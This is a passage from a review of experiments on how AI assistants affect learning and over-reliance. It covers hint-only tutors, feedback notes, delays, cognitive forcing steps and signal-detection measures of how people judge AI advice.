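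The feedback was a short note shown between practice problems. A language model wrote it from the participant's chat record, under three headings: "How you used the assistant", "What that meant for your practice" and "Something to notice". Below them, a bar showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". If the participant had requested the full solution, the model could write that "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". It was not allowed to recommend that the participant do more of the next problem alone.

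Maier and colleagues kept all advice, praise and blame out of the notes to see what participants would choose once they knew how they were working. If the notes had told participants to use the assistant less, some would have done so to please the researchers.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they requested the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
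| No assistant | 146 | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Access to the assistant alone did no detectable harm, but its true effect on test scores could plausibly range from a loss of ten percentage points to a gain of five. That range includes the six-point loss in the second fraction trial by Liu and colleagues, so the experiment does not show that this kind of assistant is harmless.

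Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that received feedback with the two that had the assistant but no feedback. With feedback, people requested the full answer on about one problem in nine instead of one in six, and they solved about 65% of the test problems instead of 60%. The effects look larger as odds ratios (0.47 for requesting an answer and 1.51 for solving a test problem) because these estimate the change for a given person, and people differed enormously. Around 60% of the participants with an assistant never requested a full answer, so feedback could not reduce their requests.

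The evidence that test scores improved is weaker than the evidence that requests fell. Maier and colleagues preregistered one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the expected direction, and both results were statistically significant. Under the stricter two-sided standard, both odds ratios narrowly miss significance. A simpler comparison of group averages clearly supports the drop in requests, but the gain in test scores remains borderline.

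The drop in requests also seems too small to explain the whole gain. Across all the groups with an assistant, a 10-point increase in the percentage of problems on which people requested the full answer was associated with 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. Feedback reduced that percentage by five points. Even if requesting answers caused all of the poorer performance, this reduction would raise the odds by only about 20%, but the experiment found a 50% increase. The notes may also have led people to pay more attention to the method, or chance may have made the effect look larger than it is.

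Feedback did little to stop people from requesting their first full answer. About 38% of the group with feedback alone did so at least once, about the same share as in the group with only the assistant. But after requesting one answer, people with feedback requested the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% without feedback. This suggests that the feedback interrupted a habit as it was forming, which a warning at the start of the session could not have done.

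However, the notes did not make people better at judging their own ability. Those who had read them predicted their test scores no more accurately, and their confidence was no better a guide to whether an answer was right. The notes may have worked as reminders and taught people little about themselves. If so, the restraint would probably fade once the notes stopped.

People who doubted their own ability requested more answers and did worse on the test. They resemble the drivers who crash more and wear seat belts less often. Maier and colleagues found no sign that feedback worked less well for such people, but the experiment was too small to rule that out.

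### Points and payment

The points scheme was meant to reward effort directly. Participants under this scheme earned 10 points for a correct answer if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. All other participants earned 10 points for each correct answer, however they reached it.

The points scheme had no significant effect on requests for full answers (an odds ratio of 0.66) or on test performance (0.76, towards worse performance). The group with points alone had the lowest test score of the five, though this could be chance. People in this group asked for help on about three-quarters as many problems as people who had only the assistant. But when they asked, they wanted the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% in the group with feedback alone. The scheme seems to have discouraged people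 from using the assistant in general, including for hints, which didn't reduce the points available. One participant asked for help in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points", although a hint would have left the full 10 available.

The points had no cash value, so larger rewards might have worked better. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers while they used an AI that was usually wrong. Payment raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, which is less than half of the way to the 27% that people reached without the AI. Because the payment rewarded accuracy rather than effort, the experiment tested a remedy for over-reliance but not for lost practice.

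### What the feedback result means for passive protection

The feedback result counts against a simple preference for passive measures. After reading the notes, people asked for fewer answers, even though they didn't have to change anything and the assistant would still give any answer on request. They also did better on their own, though this finding is less certain. The Chilean emails had a similar effect on a high-stakes exam. These effects are larger than the experience with seat belts suggested for information of this kind.

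But the notes had an advantage over most active measures because users only had to make the decision, not remember to make it. The notes appeared automatically between problems, and participants had to confirm that they had read each one before continuing. In this respect the notes were more like the text messages that helped young adults buckle up than the failed television campaign. However, participants read about nine notes in one short, paid session. A student who saw one after every homework problem for a year would probably start clicking them away.

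Every group with an assistant had the hint-first default, so the experiment did not test the default's effect. Maier and colleagues suspect that the assistant did no clear harm because people had to ask outright for an answer. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever requested a full answer, whereas most people with an assistant in the second fraction trial by Liu and colleagues used it mainly to get answers. The two trials differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If Maier and colleagues are right, the default already provided much of the protection before anyone read a note.

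Feedback could be more or less useful with an assistant that volunteers complete solutions. There would be more answer-seeking to reduce, but users would have to ask for a hint on each problem and stop reading before the solution appeared. The Chilean trial is stronger evidence on this point, because Gallegos describes no hint-first default in his assistant and nearly all the students also used ordinary AI tools. His emails improved exam results even though students could get complete answers at any time. But he had no group with a hint-first assistant either, so his trial can't show whether changing the assistant would have helped the students more.

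## Experiments that change how help is given

AI assistants follow standing instructions that their designers write and users usually don't see. Changing these instructions is an easy way to make an assistant give hints instead of answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students ordinary GPT-4 and others a version instructed to give hints, then tested everyone without AI.

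### A tutor that prevented a loss

The trial ran in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. It covered four 90-minute maths sessions (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In each session, the teacher explained a topic and the students practised, then took an exam on similar problems with no laptop, book or notes. Practice and exam marks both counted towards their grades.

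During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, a second had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had "GPT Tutor", which followed teacher-designed instructions to give step-by-step hints and withhold the answer. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions so that it would not invent wrong ones. Students could not switch the instructions off, so GPT Tutor was a constraint.

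Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than students with no AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, which students took without laptops, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them. GPT Tutor therefore prevented the loss seen with GPT Base, but its users' gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might do more.

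In the chat logs, most students simply asked GPT Base for the answer. It was right only 51% of the time, so many of them copied mistakes onto their worksheets. Both problems may help explain why GPT Base did harm. The comparison with GPT Tutor does not isolate the effect of holding back answers, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions. Some of the 17% loss may have come from studying wrong answers, which would happen less with current models. But accuracy alone does not seem to remove the harm, since the second fraction trial by Liu and colleagues found a loss even though its assistant had the correct solutions.

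Students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, but they did worse on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than the others, but they had not. This is a strong argument against relying on opt-in modes, since a student who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to turn one on. It also shows that passive protection carries a risk similar to the lulling effect of medicine caps, because a student who feels well taught by a hint-giving tutor may study less for the next exam.

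High marks with AI can mislead teachers as well. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a course on mathematical proofs, students who received AI support earlier than others got higher homework marks, but there was no significant difference on a midterm without AI. Once all the students had access, those who sent the chatbot more messages tended to do worse on the next exam. Students with less confidence in their own ability also used AI more, so the messages may partly have been a sign of difficulty rather than its cause.

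### A button that revealed the best move

Two of the researchers from the Turkish trial, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, joined Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD for a longer experiment with chess players, published in 2025. This experiment comes closest to testing whether people can protect their own learning when an assistant makes answers easy to get. The 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and trained at home for twelve weeks. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), they had all trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They were paid $10 plus up to $150 in bonuses.

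The players practised against a chess engine set to their own level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the platform alerted them at critical positions that there was an optimal move but did not show it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the optimal move, or revealed it and explained why it mattered. Everyone received these tips, and the researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

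Players without the button improved by 64% over the twelve weeks and players with it by 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The difference remained when the researchers retested the players weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. This is stronger evidence of lasting harm than the fraction trials, which had no later test.

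Players went from clicking the button about five times per game in the first week to eleven times per game in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games than players without it, and many said that clicking made training feel less rewarding. Playing fewer games could explain part of the difference in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%, which leaves more than half of the gap unexplained.

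The rest probably came from lost practice within the games. Players who asked for help in positions that were hard but within their ability learned less, while requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea that an answer does harm by replacing practice, since a position far beyond a player's ability offers little useful practice to replace. However, players chose when to ask for help, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups.

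The players' use of the button rose even though they knew it was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Players could also see a summary of their tip use on their profile pages. The feedback notes in the experiment by Maier and colleagues worked better, perhaps because they appeared automatically, while the chess players had to open a profile page and draw their own conclusions.

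Motivation helped somewhat. The button reduced learning much less for players who had spent more hours per week on chess before the experiment, though even they learned less than similar players without it. Skill did not help, as strong players overused the button too. Self-restraint therefore worked best for the keenest players, who probably needed protection least, just as the people most likely to wear seat belts tend to be the safer drivers.

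The experiment may overstate how much people would overuse help elsewhere. The platform had a leaderboard that ranked players on engagement and performance, and if moves from the button counted towards it, players had a reason besides ease to click. Glessmer adds that chess offers a clearly correct answer and a clear win, so an assistant that only suggests things to consider might be less harmful. Both groups seem to have learned more than club members who did not use the platform, but the researchers did not assign those members at random, so the platform's users may have been more motivated.

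The researchers also asked the players which kind of training they would choose next time. Of those who had had the button, 40% chose training with no tips, making it the most popular option. Glessmer takes this to mean that they wanted to avoid the temptation. Some may just have found the tips annoying, and the question was hypothetical, so their answers didn't bind them. But if Glessmer is right, many players would have welcomed a constraint, which weakens the objection that constraints are paternalistic.

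It also suggests a safeguard between a constraint and an opt-in mode, in which users decide once, before they start, to lock the answers away for the whole course. That takes one act of self-control instead of one at every move. The lock matters, because good intentions at the start may not last. In Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*,

 a study of teenagers learning maths with a chatbot, students overwhelmingly chose guided support beforehand. Once the chat began, they mostly made practical requests and almost never checked their own understanding.

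A lock would still protect only the players who chose to use it. Suppose 40% of the players with the button had locked it and gained 64%, like the players who never had it, while the rest gained 30%. The average gain would then have been about 44%, well below the 64% achieved by removing the button for everyone.

### A delay that did not help

Hamsa Bastani concludes that designers should ration help, for example by making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting requests per session, but the chess experiment did not test such limits. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a much longer delay and found the opposite of what they had predicted.

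Fischer and colleagues gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second group could also question an AI tutor, based on GPT-4 and the course material, from the start. A third group had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer. In their preregistration, the researchers predicted that the delay would help because students would read the text properly before asking about it.

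Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, a difference that chance could explain. The gap of 0.21 between the two tutor groups is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the delay didn't help than that it did harm.

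Students with free access to the tutor read for almost six minutes on average before typing their first question, so they did not need a delay to make them read. They then used the tutor gradually more. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues think these students had accumulated questions they would have done better to resolve while reading. They also had ten minutes less with a tutor that seems to have been useful, which alone may explain the result.

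This result is compatible with that of the chess experiment, where the button did exactly what the players were trying to learn. Here, as in the Middlebury trial, the assistant did little of the work that students needed to practise, and they had no strong reason to avoid that work. Constraining the assistant therefore had little harm to prevent, but it could still get in the way of useful help.

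Students were also wrong about the best timing. Those who had studied without AI thought one should read for about 17 minutes before using an AI tutor, and those who had used one thought about 15. Both the researchers and the students would have recommended a delay that did not help. If designers build a mistaken intuition about learning into a default, it affects everyone, and users may not notice.

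The delay might still have helped the students it was meant for, those who procrastinate or are easily distracted. Fischer and colleagues found no clear benefit from the tutor for these students, but their analysis combined the two tutor groups, so it doesn't show whether the delay itself helped.

### Tutors that ask questions

A tutor can also change the help itself, as ChatGPT's study mode does, by asking questions and checking understanding instead of explaining everything at once. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. The control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off.

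In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and technical problems had reduced the time some of them spent studying. OpenAI published these early findings in March 2026, before finishing the analysis. It also sells the product, so a full account of both exams would be more persuasive than its summary.

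The trial compared study mode with the web and had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the questions helped. Study mode may have helped because it is a good tutor, or simply because students could ask a chatbot about microeconomics. At Middlebury, access to ordinary AI tools brought a similar relative gain, about 12% on the first test, although the tests and students were different.

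*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi ran in five British secondary schools. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, worked on maths questions online. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, one group received a prewritten hint about their mistake and the other chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. LearnLM's instructions were to guide pupils towards finding their own mistake without revealing the answer. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages and could change it before the pupil saw it.

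Pupils then tried the same question again. After a written hint, 65% got it right, compared with 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 93% after a chat with LearnLM. The first question of the next unit is a better measure of learning, because pupils answered it before getting any help on the new topic. Success rates on that question were 56% after hints, 61% after human tutoring and 66% after LearnLM.

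The trial shows convincingly that LearnLM did better than written hints, but not that it did better than human tutors, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. It also offers some evidence that an assistant that withholds answers can produce a gain, whereas the one in Turkey only prevented a loss. However, the gain is relative to a short written hint, and pupils who chatted also received more attention. The trial did not compare LearnLM with an ordinary chatbot.

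The human supervisors may also have contributed a good deal. They approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. Their most common reason for stepping in was to adjust the pace so that pupils would not get frustrated. This accounted for 44% of interventions, or about one in nine of all messages. One tutor said LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain an answer they had already found when they just wanted to move on. Without the supervisors, some of these pupils might have stopped trying.

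*HelpCoach* (2026) also reports a gain, from a small experiment with a different design. Its tool guides learners to ask an AI for specific help while they solve problems. Users improved by 1.9 points on a measure of retention, compared with 0.3 points for users of a baseline version. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have just pasted in the code and then the response.

### When withholding answers fails

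Questions and hints are of little use to someone who doesn't know how to respond to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. Combining the two worked best. Novices who received only reflective prompts often failed to act on them. The comparison covers revisions, not what students could later do alone, but students who don't act on a prompt get no practice from it.

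An assistant can also keep asking questions long after the questions have stopped helping. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore et al., 2026) analysed 1,260 sessions in which university students planned solutions to chemistry problems with an AI tutor. The tutor had instructions never to solve the problem and to give increasingly specific hints after mistakes. The researchers looked for moments when students were stuck, meaning they made an error, sounded unsure or asked for help.

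Students who had just become stuck gave a fully correct answer on their next turn 40% of the time, but this fell to 19% after six or more turns. A scripted question from the tutor was associated with a recovery rate 20 percentage points higher at the start, but only 3 points higher by the fourth turn. Over the same period, the advantage associated with addressing the student's error rose from 5 to 12 points. After one scripted question had failed, 28% of students recovered on the next turn if the tutor asked another, compared with 40% if it addressed the error instead.

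In a fifth of the sessions, students left before reaching the calculation. Many had been stuck repeating the same exchange, in which the tutor asked which concepts the problem involved and they could not say. These are observational data, and students who stay stuck for longer probably differ from those who recover quickly, so the tutor's questions may not have caused the failures. The records also cover only the next turn. Direct answers went with slightly lower recovery at every stage, so the data don't support handing over the answer as the remedy.

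Ahtisham and colleagues also tested how a simple ban on answers affects an assistant's behaviour. They took 150 of the moments when students were stuck and had a newer model, GPT 5.6, respond to each. When told only to act as a tutor, it gave a direct answer about half the time. When told to guide the student and not give the answer, it always asked a follow-up question and never offered even a partial answer. The actual chemistry tutor, which had much longer instructions, responded in far more varied ways. A one-line constraint is therefore easy to write but crude, and a fair comparison with active protection should count the work of writing a better one.

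Help that suits weak students may also be wrong for strong ones. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week physics trial in which 121 high-school students had to use a system that recommended exercises. Low achievers who received AI hints on how to approach the solutions improved by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers made no significant gains in physics, and their ability to regulate their own learning fell by 0.48 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because each group was small. But they raise the possibility that managing students' help for them weakens their habit of managing it themselves, which is the main argument for boosts.

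In two trials of AI-generated programming hints, *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) found that prompts that got students to reflect better also left them less satisfied with the hints. Dissatisfied students have more reason to switch off such prompts when they are a default setting, though they can't do so when a school platform requires them.

### Constraints, and the missing trial of a default

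Most of these experiments tested constraints.

| Trial | Safeguard | Step on the ladder | Compared with | Result without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints only | Constraint | Ordinary GPT-4; no AI | Avoided the 17% loss; no gain over no AI |
| Chess experiment | No button for the best move | Constraint | The same tips plus the button | 64% improvement, against 30% |
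| Fischer and colleagues | No tutor for ten minutes | Constraint | Tutor from the start; no AI | No clear gain over no AI; probably worse than free access |
| OpenAI | Study mode | Opt-in mode, but assigned in the trial | Web resources without AI | About 15% higher in one subject, no clear difference in the other |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Questions that don't reveal the answer | Constraint, with human supervision | Human tutors; written hints | 66% correct on the next topic, against 61% and 56% |

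In the study mode trial, OpenAI assigned the mode to students, so the results show its effect on people who have it, but not how many would choose it.

None of the trials compared a group given a constraint with a group that researchers asked to hold back. Bastani and colleagues compared a constraint with no safeguard, and the chess experiment compared one with no safeguard other than the players' own restraint. Neither the trial of the Chilean emails nor the fraction experiment, which tested feedback, included a constraint. Each kind of protection has beaten ordinary use in at least one good trial, but nobody seems to have tested them against each other.

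Researchers also seem not to have tested a true default, which would mean randomly giving people an assistant that starts with either hints or answers and lets them switch. The nearest design is a set of AI teaching assistants for programming that held back solutions unless students clicked "See Solution". *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes why students clicked. Some were short of time before a deadline, and some admitted to laziness. "Don't give us the option to be lazy," one of them asked. Others had already solved the problem and wanted to compare their solution with the tool's. A constraint would have stopped all of these students, although only those who had not yet tried the problem were losing practice.

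The chess experiment hints at how a weak default might perform. Players with the button first received an alert without the solution and had to click to see the move, much as participants in the fraction experiment had to ask for a complete answer. The chess experiment can therefore be read as comparing a constraint with a default that anyone could override in a second, and the constraint did far better. In the fraction experiment, however, most people never asked for a full answer, perhaps because they had to type the request or because they practised for only one short session. Baltimore's water heaters suggest that the effort of changing a setting matters, but not how much effort would be enough to protect a student who could get an answer with one click every evening for a year.

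## Experiments that slow users down before they accept an answer

Withholding answers suits a student preparing for an exam, but a manager or doctor who consults an assistant usually needs the answer. The main danger for them is over-reliance, which designers can try to prevent with cognitive forcing, an extra step that gives people time to think before they see or accept an answer. Trials of these steps measured how well people judge advice while they have the AI, but did not test what they can do without it.

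### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people still judge the result. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

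Participants with an assistant could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Across all puzzles, they solved 71% when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong, while people without an assistant solved 46%. Having the assistant also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100.

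The 80% figure overstates the harm. It leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, and many of those who followed the wrong answer would have given it anyway, since people without an assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall. If all of that loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, the advice turned about 27 in every 100 of those answers from right to wrong, which is still a lot. But following a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone surrendered, because they may have reached the same answer by their own reasoning.

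In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave didn't test the money and the feedback separately, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

The same people also solved one puzzle each without the assistant. Those with money and feedback got 64% of these right, but only 46% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong. In the control group the figures were 42% and 31%. Wrong advice therefore cost the motivated group about 19 points and the control group about 12. Motivation made people better at the puzzles in general, but it doesn't seem to have reduced what they lost by having a faulty assistant. (One unaided puzzle per person is a rough baseline.)

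An assistant can also keep people from noticing that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and used a model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI chose "I don't know" for 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult the AI. As mentioned earlier, payment only partly restored accuracy in these experiments.

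### Where cognitive forcing comes from

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. The simplest form makes people wait before the advice appears. Another hides the advice until they ask for it. A designer can also have people record their own answer before seeing the AI's and then let them change it, or have them state why the AI might be wrong before they accept its suggestion.

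Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others had to click for it, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

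When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time. The figure was 27% with a forcing step and 49% without any AI. The forcing steps closed a little under half of the gap between seeing the wrong advice immediately and having no AI. The researchers found no significant differences between the three steps.

Over all the questions, however, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. The gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and the loss of 5 when it is right would cancel out if the AI were wrong about one time in five. With a more reliable assistant, a step before every answer would lower overall accuracy, which would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer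 did much more harm than rejecting a right one. This calculation is rough because the loss of 5 points could be chance and people might behave differently with a better assistant.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people least liked the designs that worked best. There is good reason to expect this, since an analysis of more than 100 studies, cited in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. But the experiment's own evidence is mostly that participants who liked and trusted a design less did better when the AI was wrong. This correlation might only mean that people who trust an AI both like it and follow its mistakes. Average liking was 3.6 out of 5 with forcing and 3.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance, although people did find the forcing designs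 more complex.

### Trials with language models

Later results are mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions prompting people to reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

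Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on the plans that many assistants now write before carrying out a task. The 214 participants reviewed five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, which comes close to asking why the AI might be wrong. Another group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and the control group just clicked "Proceed".

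People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who imagined a failure accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of a difference between the two forcing steps than of a benefit from using either one. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) offers a possible explanation for others to test, which is that too much friction overloads people and leads them to surrender their judgment again.

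A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first, most likely because the outcome was coded backwards. It gives people who looked for assumptions less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But it also ranks all four groups in the opposite order from the first analysis, and it makes tasks with errors look easier than tasks without, although people did worse on the ones with errors. If the outcome was coded backwards, the second analysis favours looking for assumptions over no forcing step.

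Participants' opinions again didn't match the results. They rated the double exercise as the most helpful, though it did no better than looking for assumptions alone. Not everyone disliked the friction. In interviews, 12 people tried both single exercises and the plain button. Seven named the button as the least useful, and only one preferred it overall. That person complained that imagining a failure "interrupted my thought process".

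Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, found a similar mismatch between accuracy gains and preferences in an exploratory study of 98 people who checked factual claims. Participants answered first and could then request advice in one of eight styles. Advice that led them through the logic step by step was associated with some of the largest gains in accuracy, but they preferred a style that pointed them to loosely related context. The study paired each style with only five claims, so the claims themselves may explain the difference. Even after answering first, participants requested advice on 77% of the claims.

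Another approach is to make answers easier to check instead of harder to accept. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites work in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw the AI's complete solution than when they saw part of it. Partial solutions add friction because people have to fill in the rest, but they also give people less to check.

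### Equal accuracy with a lower standard of evidence

People can change how they judge without becoming more or less accurate. Signal detection theory describes such changes by separating sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, from criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes.

Suppose two analysts each look through 200 files for a suspect, who appears in 100 of them.

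| | Cautious analyst | Hasty analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches reported | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False matches reported | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | −0.51 |

Both analysts are right 75% of the time, but the hasty one reports four times as many false matches. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and the criterion is c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the share of real matches the analyst reports and F is the share of non-matching files the analyst reports as matches. Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The cautious analyst's sensitivity is therefore 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and the criterion is −½ (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51. A lower criterion means the analyst accepts weaker evidence.

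*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures with 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

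Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the criterion was lower in all three groups that saw recommendations, by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. If the cautious analyst's criterion fell by 0.34 and sensitivity stayed the same, the analyst would wrongly accept 17 of every 100 non-matches instead of 10, and find 72 of every 100 real matches instead of 60. This would be bad in a criminal investigation, where a false match is the worse error, but could be welcome in a first screening for disease, where a missed case is worse.

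Tools for considering alternatives did not preserve people's standard of evidence once they had seen a recommendation. People who had the tools but no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. They took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who had only the recommendation, and were no more accurate.

Signal detection can also show whether a safeguard makes people better judges of advice or merely more suspicious. Here, a hit means rejecting wrong advice and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the safeguard, then with it.

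| Safeguard | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT's limits (Puppart and Aru) | 44% → 51% | 19% → 37% | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| Forcing steps (Buçinca and colleagues) | 36% → 52% | about 28% → 33% | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Money and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20% → 42% | 12% → 8% | 0.3 → 1.2 |

These sensitivities are rough because they come from group averages, and the tasks differ too much to compare rows. Within each row, sensitivity fell with the text, rose somewhat with the forcing steps and rose a great deal with money and feedback. Feedback may have helped by showing people when the assistant was wrong, which a pause can't do. Outside an experiment, though, few people learn straight away whether an answer was right.

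### Whether friction is passive protection

Like a constraint, a forcing step is imposed by the designer and can't be skipped, but it guarantees only a pause. People can spend a 30-second wait looking at their phones, or type in any answer to get to the AI's. The seat belt interlock had the same weakness. A forcing step only delays the answer for someone who doesn't think, whereas a tutor that gives only hints never gives them the answer.

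Friction is therefore passive protection against forgetting to stop, but users still have to protect themselves actively against accepting a wrong answer. Even so, friction can have an advantage over advice that people have to remember. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when steps were imposed at the moment of decision than when they were taught about errors of judgment. This is one of the few comparisons between imposed steps and education, though the doctors were reasoning without AI.

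Requiring people to ask for the advice seems to protect them least. When Marcoccia and colleagues made people request the AI's answer, they requested it for an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions and chose "I don't know" for 2% of questions. In a later experiment, where the answer appeared automatically, people chose "I don't know" for 1%. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two arrangements, but both figures are far below the 32% to 35% among people without AI.

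A compulsory wait may not lead people to question the assistant either, since having plenty of time didn't do so in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, but people followed wrong advice about as often under the limit (72%) as with unlimited time (75%).

Asking people to answer first or to look for a weakness in the AI's answer is more promising, because they have to produce something. Recording their own answer first can also reveal a disagreement with the AI that they might otherwise miss. But people can fake either step, and in the meal experiment answering first did not clearly work better than waiting.

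### Habituation and who benefits least

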